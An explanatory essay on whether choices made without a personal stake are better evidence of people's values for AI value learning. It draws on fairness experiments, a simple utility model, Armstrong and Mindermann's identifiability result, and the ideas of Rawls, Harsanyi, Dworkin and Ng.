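# Disinterested choices as evidence of human values

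## What a disinterested choice is

A disinterested choice is one from which the chooser can foresee no personal gain or loss. Judges make such choices at work, and so does anyone who decides how two strangers should share a sum of money. Moral philosophers and economists have long studied them. These choices now also matter to research on artificial intelligence, because engineers who want a system to act on people's values have to decide which of their choices it should learn from. One proposal is to give disinterested choices extra weight.

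Suppose a woman divides 100 euros between herself and a stranger and keeps 70. In a separate choice, she divides 100 euros between two strangers and gives each of them 50. She knows nothing about any of the strangers. If an AI system has a record of both choices, which one should guide it when it acts on her values, for example by managing her charitable giving or advising her on how to share a bonus among her staff?

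The even split seems to reflect her idea of a fair division, since she was dividing other people's money and had no reason to tilt it. The 70–30 split then seems to reflect the same idea, skewed by self-interest. But one could just as well say that the 70–30 split is better evidence of her values, because only in that choice would being fair have cost her money.

A choice is disinterested when the chooser has no stake in it, meaning that she personally stands to gain or lose nothing from the outcome, whether money, a job or somebody's good opinion. The woman may still care a great deal how the two strangers fare, so "disinterested" does not mean "uninterested". *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow 2006) sets a high standard. Its impartial spectator, a third party who judges a case between others, has no stake "real or imagined" and never expects to have one. Probably nobody meets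 that standard, because a person with no material claim may still identify with one side, and past experience can slant a judgment even where self-interest plays no part. Konow therefore works with a "quasi-spectator", who has no salient stake and knows a good deal about the case, though not everything.

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or ratings, so that an AI can act on it. Elicitation is the procedure a researcher or company uses to obtain a choice or judgment, including the wording, the options and any payment that depends on the answer. It matters even in a case as simple as the woman's. If she split real banknotes with the stranger but only ticked a box on a questionnaire about the other two, the gap between 70 and 50 might be partly due to the questionnaire, and not only to her having no stake in the second choice.

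### How AI systems learn from choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes much of the way chatbots respond. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A survey with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example of one such preference. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. From many such pairs, the reward model learns to score preferred answers above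 rejected ones. Some of these judgments come from paid raters and some from ordinary users, who choose between two replies or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, starts from what people do instead of from their verdicts on answers, and infers the goals that would explain their behaviour. Both approaches make much the same assumption, that people mostly choose what they prefer, with some random error, and that their preferences can stand for their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out this assumption and criticises it.

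That last step is easy to take without noticing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on how people currently understand their options. Both of the woman's divisions show a preference, but it is disputed whether both show a value in this more demanding sense.

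The difference matters because people's choices don't always agree. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and limits it by buying only a few small bags at a time. When those run out, the pantry orders large bags, then more large bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. Buying small bags and emptying large ones are both the owner's choices, but they conflict. More data of the same kind would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat without showing what the owner wants.

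Circumstances can be a source of conflict, as self-control can. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe two scientists who review papers for a conference, one writing 800 words per review and the other 400. The longer reviews come from a senior professor with little teaching, and the shorter ones from a junior researcher who works sixty-hour weeks and writes them at midnight, so the difference in length doesn't show that the professor is more conscientious. Lambert adds that the way preferences are elicited can also matter, since people may answer differently when they see more than two options, when the layout changes, or when they have already labelled many examples in a row. Social pressure is another source, and it doesn't show in behaviour. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts career before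 relationships behaves identically whether the motive is ambition or other people's expectations.

Most of what people care about also never shows up in their behaviour. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He values not having one there, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines a person's values as covering every outcome the person cares about, each paired with how good or bad the person would judge it on meeting it. People get to show their attitudes to only a small part of these outcomes. Disinterested choices are therefore useful for a reason unrelated to their purity. The woman's shopping, savings and working hours carry very little information about how she would want two strangers to share 100 euros, and asking her to divide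 the money supplies some.

A value learner with conflicting data needs a rule about which choices to trust, and it cannot derive that rule from the choices themselves. Any such rule contains a normative assumption about which behaviour reflects a person's values. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An AI that already knows Ben hates anchovies can infer a mistake, but it could not do so from the act alone.

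Researchers already use rules of this kind. Some welfare economists set aside choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of decision-making that give more evidential weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation. Giving more weight to choices in which the chooser has no stake is a similar rule, and it has the same problem. As Edelman and colleagues point out, somebody has to decide what counts as a distorting condition, and that cannot be determined from preferences. The decision is fairly easy for addiction, since many addicts wish they chose otherwise. It is harder for wanting money for oneself, because most people do not regard that as an affliction.

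### Four ways to remove or hide a stake

The simplest way to get a disinterested choice is to have someone decide for strangers. Konow points to judges, juries, arbitrators and regulators as everyday examples of the impartial spectator, and the law often bars them from cases in which they have an interest. On Konow's account, which draws on Adam Smith, spectators should learn everything relevant about the parties and may use their own experience to understand it. They can also have feelings. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, distinguish Smith's spectator, who imagines being in the other person's shoes, from the "ideal observer" of some later philosophers, who knows everything and feels nothing. Neither has anything to gain or lose from the outcome. The decision can also have real consequences, because the strangers can receive the money.

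Behind a veil of ignorance, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Suppose the woman divides her 100 euros between person A and person B, and a coin toss then decides which of the two she is. She is now what economists call a stakeholder, a person whose own payoff depends on the decision, and she has as much at stake as she did when she kept 70 euros. But she cannot favour herself, because she does not know which share will be hers. Her choice is disinterested only in that limited sense, and self-interest can still shape it. An even split may express her idea of fairness, or it may express caution, since it guarantees her 50 euros. Aguiar and colleagues therefore class the veil as a first-person procedure and the spectator as a third-person one, even though both aim at impartiality.

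A coin toss hides a person's position completely, but a veil that relies on people imagining they don't know their class, sex or talents hides it less well. *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives the example of a wealthy respondent who reasons as if she might be anyone but still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. Konow adds that the chooser has to know enough about a society to judge its institutions, but not so much that she can again choose out of self-interest, and it is unclear where that line falls.

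A person can also decide about a future they will not live to see, such as how much of a forest should still stand in three hundred years. They therefore have no stake in the outcome and do not have to pretend ignorance. But most judgments about the far future are only stated, not carried out or paid for. If someone does pay, for example through a tax today that protects the forest, the payment gives them a stake and the choice is no longer disinterested.

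Distance in time may change how people think as well as what they stand to gain. Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem unlikely or far from themselves, the present or where they are. The economist Robin Hanson argues in the essay *Beware Far Values* that this "far" thinking gives basic values more weight and practical constraints less. If Hanson is right, a question about the year 2300 removes the chooser's stake and also changes how they think, so a researcher who sees a different answer cannot easily tell which change caused it.

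A will disposes of actual property and courts enforce it, so writing one is more binding than giving an opinion about the distant future. The person who writes it gives up nothing she could have enjoyed, because she can use the money for as long as she lives and it is no use to her afterwards. However, the people in a will are rarely strangers. She has loved some of them for decades and may owe one of them a favour. If the heirs know what they will inherit, that may also affect how they treat her while she is alive, which gives her some stake in the choice.

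Since these four procedures have different weaknesses, agreement between them would be stronger evidence than the same result from many repetitions of one. Suppose the woman divides evenly between strangers, evenly behind the coin toss, and evenly among three children in her will. Indifference could explain the first choice, caution the second, and family convention the third, but a taste for equal shares explains all three better than any one of these does.

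### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that disinterested choices are useful evidence alongside self-interested ones. A value learner cannot determine from the 70–30 split alone whether the woman thinks strangers deserve less or simply wanted the money. With the even split as well, it can begin to separate how she thinks people should share from how much she wants for herself.

The strong form holds that disinterested choices should override self-interested ones. An AI that followed this rule would treat the 70–30 split as an error. The next time it divided 100 euros between her and a stranger on her behalf, it would give the stranger 50, and she might well feel that it had stopped working for her. A defender could narrow the claim so that disinterested choices settle only what she thinks is fair between people, not what she does with her own money. This more plausible version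 would apply when, for example, an AI asks her what tax rates she thinks are just and tries to discount the rate that suits her income.

Overriding someone's choices requires a reason. Stanford's slides list several that can justify an AI in doing so, including serious harm to third parties and preferences formed in poor conditions such as fatigue. By keeping 70 euros, the woman leaves the stranger 20 euros worse off than an even split would. That may be a good reason for an AI to prefer the even split, but it is based on the stranger's interests. It does not support the strong form's claim that the even split is better evidence of what the woman values.

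People who think disinterested choices reveal values believe that self-interest makes those values harder to measure. Konow and a co-author write of "moral biases", distortions that self-interest creates and that obscure researchers' measures of how people want goods distributed among others. On this view, removing people's stake in the outcome improves the measurement, but sceptics think it changes what is being measured. Hanson argues in *Far Idealism Puzzles* that what psychologists call "values" in research on abstract thinking are really ideals, abstract goals that people embrace in words, usually with pride. *On the Other Side of Values* traces a related worry through sociology, where Talcott Parsons tied the idea of values to disinterest. It argues that sociologists became too credulous towards people practised at giving respectable reasons and too critical of people who were not.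 An AI that gave extra weight to disinterested judgments could come to favour articulate people in the same way.

The weak claim can withstand much of this scepticism. Even if the woman split the strangers' money evenly partly because it looked decent, her choice is still evidence of how much she cares about equality, as long as people who care more about it split evenly more often. The strong claim is more vulnerable because it requires that a stake add only error. If part of what she values is having the 70 euros herself, a rule that discards her choice when she has a stake also discards evidence of what she values.

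## Separating a person's values from their stake

Anyone who wants to get from the woman's two divisions to her idea of fairness needs a model of how she chooses. A very small one will do. Let x be the share of the 100 euros that goes to one party. Let m be the share she thinks right for that party, w the pull of her own stake (how much each extra euro is worth to her), and k how much she minds departing from m. She picks the x that makes this expression as large as possible:

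w·x − k(x − m)²

The first part grows by the same amount with every euro. The second part is a penalty for unfairness, and the squaring makes it slight near m and steep further away. She therefore goes on taking euros until the next one would add more to the penalty than it is worth to her. The slope of the expression is w − 2k(x − m), which reaches zero when

x = m + w/(2k)

Suppose m is 50, w is 2 and k is 0.05. Then w/(2k) is 20, so she keeps 70 euros when she divides the money with a stranger. A 71st euro would be worth 2 to her but add 2.05 to the penalty. When she divides the money between two strangers, none of it is hers, so w is 0 and she gives 50.

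Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, fitted a version of this model to the choices of 96 students at a Norwegian business school. The students invested money, which doubled for some and quadrupled for others, and then proposed how to split what they and a partner had jointly produced. About 35 percent cared so little about fairness that the model predicted they would take everything. A student with a mid-range concern for fairness who thought an even split of 1,000 kroner was fair would offer 350 and keep 650.

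### What the second choice adds

The 70–30 split alone doesn't determine m, the amount her values would give her if she had no stake. m could be 50 euros, with 20 added for herself, or 60, with 10 added. If her division between strangers gives m directly, then m is 50, and her stake bias, the shift that her own stake caused, is 20 euros.

This works only if she has the same m in mind both times and nothing else shifts her choice when the stake is removed. Call any such shift b, for elicitation bias. The spectator's choice is then m + b, which still contains an unknown besides m. An observed 50 is equally consistent with m = 50 and b = 0 or with m = 55 and b = −5. In the second case, she thinks one of the strangers deserves a little more, perhaps for having done more of the work, but chooses equal shares because they are easier to defend. Her stake bias would then be 15, not 20.

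*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking more people does not reduce biases of this sort. If 10,000 spectators all lean 5 euros towards an even split, their average will be very precise but still off by 5 euros.

When w is 0, k drops out of the formula, so a spectator who cares a lot about fairness and one who barely cares both choose 50. A disinterested choice therefore shows what a spectator thinks is fair but not how much she cares about it. The wording of a question also affects her more if she cares less. If the wording acts as a small pull of, say, −0.5 in the same units as w, it moves her choice by 5 euros when k is 0.05 and by 25 euros when k is 0.01. Cappelen and colleagues had a related worry that people without a stake never have to show that they would act on the ideal they endorse, so the results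 can depend heavily on framing.

Their own solution was to leave the stake in place and vary what fairness requires. Suppose a student and her partner each invest 100 kroner, and the student's money doubles. If the partner's money doubles too, each has produced 200 of the 400 kroner, and half is fair on any of the usual views. If the partner's money quadruples, the student has produced only 200 of 600. An egalitarian still thinks half is fair, but a libertarian, who believes that people should keep what they produce, thinks the student's fair share is a third. In the model, self-interest adds the same fraction of the total to what she keeps in both situations, so comparing them cancels it out. A student who keeps 65 percent both times therefore looks like an egalitarian, while one who drops from 65 to 48 percent looks like a libertarian.

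Using this method, the researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 18.4 percent were libertarians, and 38.1 percent accepted inequalities that came from people's choices but not from their luck. These estimates describe the group rather than individual students. Of the 96 students, 75 offered their partners less than any of the three ideals required, so the researchers would have learned little by sorting individuals by ideal. An AI trying to learn what a particular woman thinks is fair would have the same problem, unless it could watch her divide money many times in well-chosen situations.

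### When the stake changes the idea of fairness

The subtraction also fails if having a stake alters m. Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, tested for this with pairs of students who each folded ten letters and stuffed them into envelopes. One student in each pair received an arbitrarily higher credit per letter. Outsiders, who received a fixed fee, divided the joint earnings of such pairs and gave the better-credited student 50.8 percent on average, so they evidently regarded the difference in credits as irrelevant. When the better-credited students divided the money themselves, they took 59.2 percent.

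Konow then had the same students divide the earnings of a new pair, in which one person had the same lucky credit they had enjoyed. The students had nothing to gain this time, so if only open self-interest had moved them before, they should have returned to an even split. Instead, they gave the person with the credit 55.8 percent, compared with the 59.2 percent they had kept for themselves. That drop could be chance for the whole group, but it is much clearer among those who had taken an unfair share. They had kept 73.2 percent for themselves and gave the person with the credit 59.1 percent.

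Konow attributes this to self-deception. People who want both the money and a clear conscience can come to believe that the larger share is fair, and they still believe it once they no longer stand to gain. The experiment can't rule out that some people repeated their earlier figure just to look consistent. Either way, a disinterested choice may still reflect self-interest if it comes just after an interested one. If an AI watched the woman keep 70 euros and then asked her about two strangers, her answer might be influenced by what she had just done.

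The Norwegian data suggest otherwise. If the students had picked whichever ideal favoured them in each situation, they could have justified taking an average of 59.3 percent where the ideals conflicted and 50 percent where they all coincided. They took 73 and 71 percent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) found a broadly similar pattern among stakeholders and impartial spectators in an experiment on risk-taking. In both groups, most people favoured some redistribution after the event, and many treated inequalities due to luck differently from those due to choices. A personal stake can therefore change the amounts people choose without changing their idea of fairness.

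### Whether self-interest is an error

The formula would be the same whether the woman's stake draws her away from her values or looking after herself is one of them, although calling w a "pull" suggests the first. She may believe, after careful thought, that an even split is fair between any two people and that it is still acceptable to put her own rent somewhat ahead of fairness to a stranger. Then the correct answer is 70 to "What do you want to do with this money?" and 50 to "What is fair between two people?". The difference reflects how much weight she gives herself rather than a mistake.

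Whether self-interest is part of a person's values or a distortion of them matters a great deal, because it is a large part of what people's choices express. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with amounts drawn at random. The researchers compared 526 candidate formulas for what the choosers cared about. In the one they selected, most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. A value learner that treated self-interest as distortion would discard the much larger of these two weights.

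Their study also shows a risk of fitting a formula as simple as the one above. When the sum is fixed, every euro given to the other person also narrows the gap between the two, so generosity and dislike of inequality look identical. A formula with one term for both combines them into a single number, which may be stable across experiments and still misdescribe the person. The m in the woman's case could combine several motives in this way.

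Responses from Konow's students suggest a partial resolution of the dispute. One student explained the division by writing, "I took advantage of the position I was put in." Another had come to think that the higher credit must have been given for a reason. The first student was knowingly selfish, so it is hard to say what an AI would be correcting. The second had a false belief about what was fair, which is a mistake even if self-interest counts among a person's values. The case for discounting a stake is therefore stronger when the stake distorts a person's beliefs than when the person simply wants the money.

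### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot choose between these readings by collecting more behavioural data unless we make further assumptions. They describe a person using a reward function and a planner, neither of which anyone can observe directly. The reward function, R, assigns a value to everything the person might do in every situation. The planner, p, contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases, and turns R into a policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation.

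Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows a person's whole policy cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly that person's behaviour. Whatever an AI then does, there is some set of values, consistent with everything the person has done, under which the AI's loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out planners of this kind, although a scientist would normally reject them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function together. On that measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. The woman may value nothing and just behave as she does, she may value doing exactly what she does at each moment and always do it, or she may hate exactly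 what she does and always choose what she hates most. Each of these takes little more than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than that. A sensible account also has to specify which of her acts were mistakes and how large the mistakes were, so it will probably be longer.

They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. If the woman's values were all reversed and she pursued the worst outcome by those values instead of the best, she would still keep 70 euros from the stranger and still divide evenly between the other two. Disinterested choices cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both fit her whole policy, which already includes those choices.

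When two theories in physics make the same predictions, it does no harm that we can't tell which is right. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, no evidence can change their relative probability, but either can be used to predict. For an AI that acts on someone's behalf, the difference can matter, because two sets of values that predict the same behaviour may require the AI to do opposite things to help.

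Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win based on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the better cards. In this hand, these opposite motives lead to the same act. In real life, one would watch Alice on another occasion, such as when she knew what Bob was holding. Removing the woman's stake is the same kind of experiment, designed to distinguish two motives. It is informative only because the observer already assumes that Alice, or the woman, pursues what she wants fairly sensibly.

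The result is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. They say the result is no reason for despair, since people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

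Trusting disinterested choices more is an assumption of this kind. It treats w as one of the woman's biases, which belong in the planner, and leaves only her idea of fairness in the reward function. The alternative is to put w in the reward function and treat her as fully rational. Both interpretations predict 70 in one choice and 50 in the other.

### Assumptions in recent work

A method for inferring preferences from behaviour can achieve a lot with a good normative assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews decades of work on such methods in economics and machine learning. Researchers in both fields know that many reward functions can explain the same choices, and they rely on the usual assumption of rough rationality to narrow them down. One project inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its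 recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Few people would object to the assumption that drivers mostly take routes they like, but the two readings differ on the equivalent assumption about dividing money.

Some recent papers try to use weaker or more realistic assumptions. Most earlier methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies someone who is still finding out what they like, so their early choices may be poor evidence of what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how a system that learns from people's choices can mistake what they want as a means for what they want in itself. For example, a choice between two cars may depend on how well each will age. The woman almost certainly wants the extra 20 euros as a means to something else, and an AI that took money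 to be her goal would serve her badly.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the technical method closest to discounting a stake. Standard reward learning uses one number for how reliably all raters' choices follow their preferences. This method sets the number separately for each rating and lowers it when a language model judges that the rating is likely to be biased. This improved what the system learned, even though the language model often had only imperfect signs of bias to go on. The same method could be applied to choices in which the person has a large stake, but that again means classing the stake as a bias. The paper also raises the question of what it means to recover a "true" preference that the person neither stated nor chose.

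*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that designers who build in uncertainty about which utility function a person has still assume that the person has one. If some values cannot be traded off against each other, no such function exists. The small model above makes a similar assumption when it gives the woman a single m. She may feel that equal shares and reward for effort both matter but have no settled view of how to combine them. If so, the number she names on a given day is partly made up in response to the question.

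Rodemann and colleagues prefer to start from explicit principles rather than observed behaviour, because they think people are fairly good at stating rational rules but rather bad at following them. For the woman, that would mean writing down "equal shares between strangers" instead of trying to estimate it from her behaviour. But someone still has to choose the principle, and a person who endorses a general rule with no money at stake is also making a disinterested judgment.

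### Inferring some values from others

Even a perfectly measured m covers only one kind of case, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example also illustrates. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the other cases the value generalization problem. Statistics can help with some of them, much as Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but it is much less reliable for very personal circumstances, and there is no data for unprecedented events.

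He proposes inferring values from other values instead. Suppose Miriam gets a flu shot. A good learner would conclude that she values not having the flu and believes the vaccine will help, whereas a simple one might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The good learner could then also predict how she feels about washing her hands in January. On this account, an outcome's value is its worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. If having the flu counts as −100 for Miriam and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 percent to 5, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. An ordinary utility function records that she prefers being vaccinated but not why.

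Disinterested choices would be useful starting points for such inferences, provided the AI also learned the reason behind them. Suppose the woman divides evenly between strangers because she thinks people have equal claims. An AI could reasonably predict that she would also want equal shares in a secret bonus scheme. If she divides evenly because unequal shares lead to quarrels, the prediction fails, since nobody quarrels over a difference they don't know about. The AI would observe the same 50 in both cases. Errors in the observed choices would also matter, since an answer that is 5 euros off because of how someone asked the question would affect every value the AI derived from it.

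The proposal still needs normative assumptions. It assumes that people are reasonably rational in connecting means with ends, which is a claim about their planner. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless. Konow's self-deceivers raise much the same question about fairness.

### What evidence can still test

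Evidence is still relevant, because the assumption contains factual claims as well as a normative one. One factual claim is that b is close to zero. Suppose the woman divides 100 euros between two strangers and receives a commission on whatever she gives to the first. With a commission of one euro per euro, she gives the first stranger 70, the same amount she kept when the share was her own. If her m is 50, halving the commission should lower that to 60. If her m is 55 and the even split came from a bias that appears only when nothing is at stake, halving it should lower the amount to 62.5. Smaller commissions should then bring it closer to 55, but it should drop to 50 when the commission is zero. That drop would show that something besides the stake had changed. The test assumes that the pull grows in proportion to the commission, and it would miss a bias present at every level of commission.

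Varying the procedure is an easier check. In one version of his experiment, Konow changed only how a form displayed the earnings, and the proportion of outsiders who chose the exactly proportional split rose from 45.8 to 79.2 percent. The average had been almost exactly fair before the change, so the original form had mostly added scatter. However, comparing two procedures reveals only the difference between their biases, not a bias they share.

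The normative claim, that w does not belong among the woman's values, is harder to establish. One can show her both divisions and ask which she stands by. Edelman and colleagues list repairs of this sort, including "laundered" preferences, which correct for known biases, and meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. If she calls the 70–30 split a lapse, that is a reason to discount it, and if she defends it, that is a reason not to. But she has no stake in her answer, so it has the weaknesses of any other judgment made without one. It counts as evidence only for someone who already accepts that people have some authority over what their values are.

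## Whether the evidence concerns moral views or personal welfare

The woman's even split between two strangers is good evidence of what she thinks is fair, because none of the money was hers. For the same reason, it is almost useless as evidence of what would make her better off. A researcher studying her welfare needs choices in which she has a stake, but her sense of fairness affects those choices too. She kept 70 euros when she could have kept all 100, so that choice understates what money is worth to her.

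Philosophers and economists have worked on both problems. Some rely on disinterested preferences above all other preferences, while others exclude them entirely. Much of this conflict disappears once it is clear what each of them was trying to find out.

### Judgments about what is fair

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), proposed that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a "fair and impartial spectator" would see it. They approve of what they did if they can sympathize with their own motives from the spectator's position, and condemn it otherwise. Smith thought people need this exercise because self-love makes their own affairs seem more important than they are. But he thought strong selfish passions can distort the imagined spectator's verdict too, much as Konow's better-paid students came to believe that their larger share was fair. The spectator can also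 demand sacrifices. Smith writes of "the propriety of resigning the greatest interests of our own" for the still greater interests of others. Such a verdict concerns what people ought to do, and would be a poor guide to what benefits them.

John Rawls set out in much more detail which judgments deserve trust. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for a reasonable way to decide between competing interests and started from the decisions of "competent judges". These are people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, will reconsider their opinions, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine each interest in a dispute as if it were their own. Rawls defined them by these traits and not by their conclusions because he later used those conclusions to test moral principles.

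Even a competent judge makes some judgments in bad conditions, so Rawls accepts only "considered" ones, which meet seven conditions:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the judgment, such as punishment for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
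4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain about the judgment.
6. Competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. The judge has not reached it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

A judgment is disinterested when the person making it is safe from its consequences and has nothing to gain from it. Rawls requires both because fear and partiality are familiar obstacles to justice. He also excludes judgments made by applying principles, because he wants to find a set of principles that would reproduce considered judgments case by case if someone applied them deliberately, and a judgment derived from a principle could not test that principle. He still allows common-sense rules such as keeping promises. The woman could therefore divide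 the money evenly because equal shares seemed obviously right, but not because she was following a theory of equality she had worked out.

### What Rawls's conditions exclude

Rawls states that requiring an actual conflict excludes every judgment on a hypothetical case. That would rule out much of what people now propose as disinterested evidence, including questionnaires about imaginary strangers, thought experiments in which people pretend not to know their own class or talents, and most questions about the distant future. Experiments in which spectators divide real money between real people would meet the requirement, but they would still fall short of Rawls's standard if the recipients had no chance to present their side.

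Rawls bans hypothetical cases because he wants people to judge problems they know and have had a chance to think about. This reason is weaker for familiar hypothetical cases. A manager who imagines sharing a bonus among her staff has probably faced a similar decision, whereas nobody has experience of allocating forests in the year 2300. A value learner could reasonably relax the ban for familiar cases and keep it for strange ones, although Rawls did not.

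Rawls's requirement that judges agree is just as demanding. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and a third don't know, he counts none of their judgments. The Norwegian business students came close to such a split, since none of the three ideals of fairness had a majority among them. Even if the students had no stake, Rawls would have set aside their views in the cases where their ideals conflicted. An AI that followed him would learn mostly about cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and very little about the disputes that people most want help with.

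Rawls took disinterested judgments about easy cases as his starting evidence. He hoped that principles drawn from them would also settle hard cases, such as how to justify punishment, to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges. He also allowed a principle to overturn some of the original judgments, if people who saw the conflict decided on reflection that the judgment was mistaken.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) drew a related distinction between two kinds of preferences within a single person. Subjective preferences are what someone actually prefers, for whatever reason. Ethical preferences are what they would prefer if they considered everyone's interests impartially, as though they had an equal chance of being anyone. A person with no stake in a choice can still have a preference that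 isn't ethical in this sense. For example, a man who divides a stranger's money between his niece and someone he has never met may favour his niece even though he gains nothing. Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that Harsanyi's later work counts such affection for family and friends among personal preferences, not moral ones.

In Harsanyi's theory, subjective preferences supply the individual utilities, and ethical preferences determine how to combine them. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains one of his proofs that these utilities should be added. The proof requires that both individual and moral evaluations of risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that a prospect be morally better whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. It follows that the morally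 better prospect is always the one with the higher sum of suitably scaled individual utilities. The usual objection, the paper reports, is that it isn't clear what these utilities measure. Their sum is a total of well-being if they measure only well-being, but not if they also include people's wishes for one another.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, raised this problem in a 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. He wanted to explain why a state could not justify excluding black students by showing that most people preferred it. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern other people's share of them. If officials count both, one person's chance of success depends partly on how much others like or respect that person.

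In Dworkin's milder example, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as his own, which Dworkin calls "a form of double counting". Although there is nothing wrong with admiring athletes, Dworkin would exclude kind external preferences like this one along with hateful ones.

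A disinterested choice usually concerns what other people get, so it nearly always expresses an external preference. Dworkin would therefore not count much of the evidence that Rawls wanted to collect. But Dworkin was asking what qualifies as a claim, while Rawls was looking for a way to weigh competing claims.

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) shows how the double counting can change a decision. He imagines a society of two people who face two possible outcomes, x and y. The man cares only about his own welfare. The woman cares about her own welfare and half as much about his, so the strength of her preference for an outcome is her welfare plus half of his.

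| Outcome | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | His preference | Her preference | Total preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher in x, but total preference is higher in y because his welfare counts one and a half times in that total. Counting the woman's concern for him therefore changes the decision from x to y, even though she prefers x by 8 to 5.

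Ng would count people's feelings about each other when those feelings affect their own welfare. A mother who loses a child suffers, which lowers her own welfare, so counting her suffering isn't double counting. He excludes concern that affects a person's choice without affecting how well their own life goes. Some economists had told him that no such concern exists, and he answers with a choice between two buttons. The first gives you enormous happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you very slightly less happiness and everyone else a pleasant life. Whichever you press, you will forget that the others exist, so you will feel neither guilt nor satisfaction about your choice. Ng expects most people to choose the second button.

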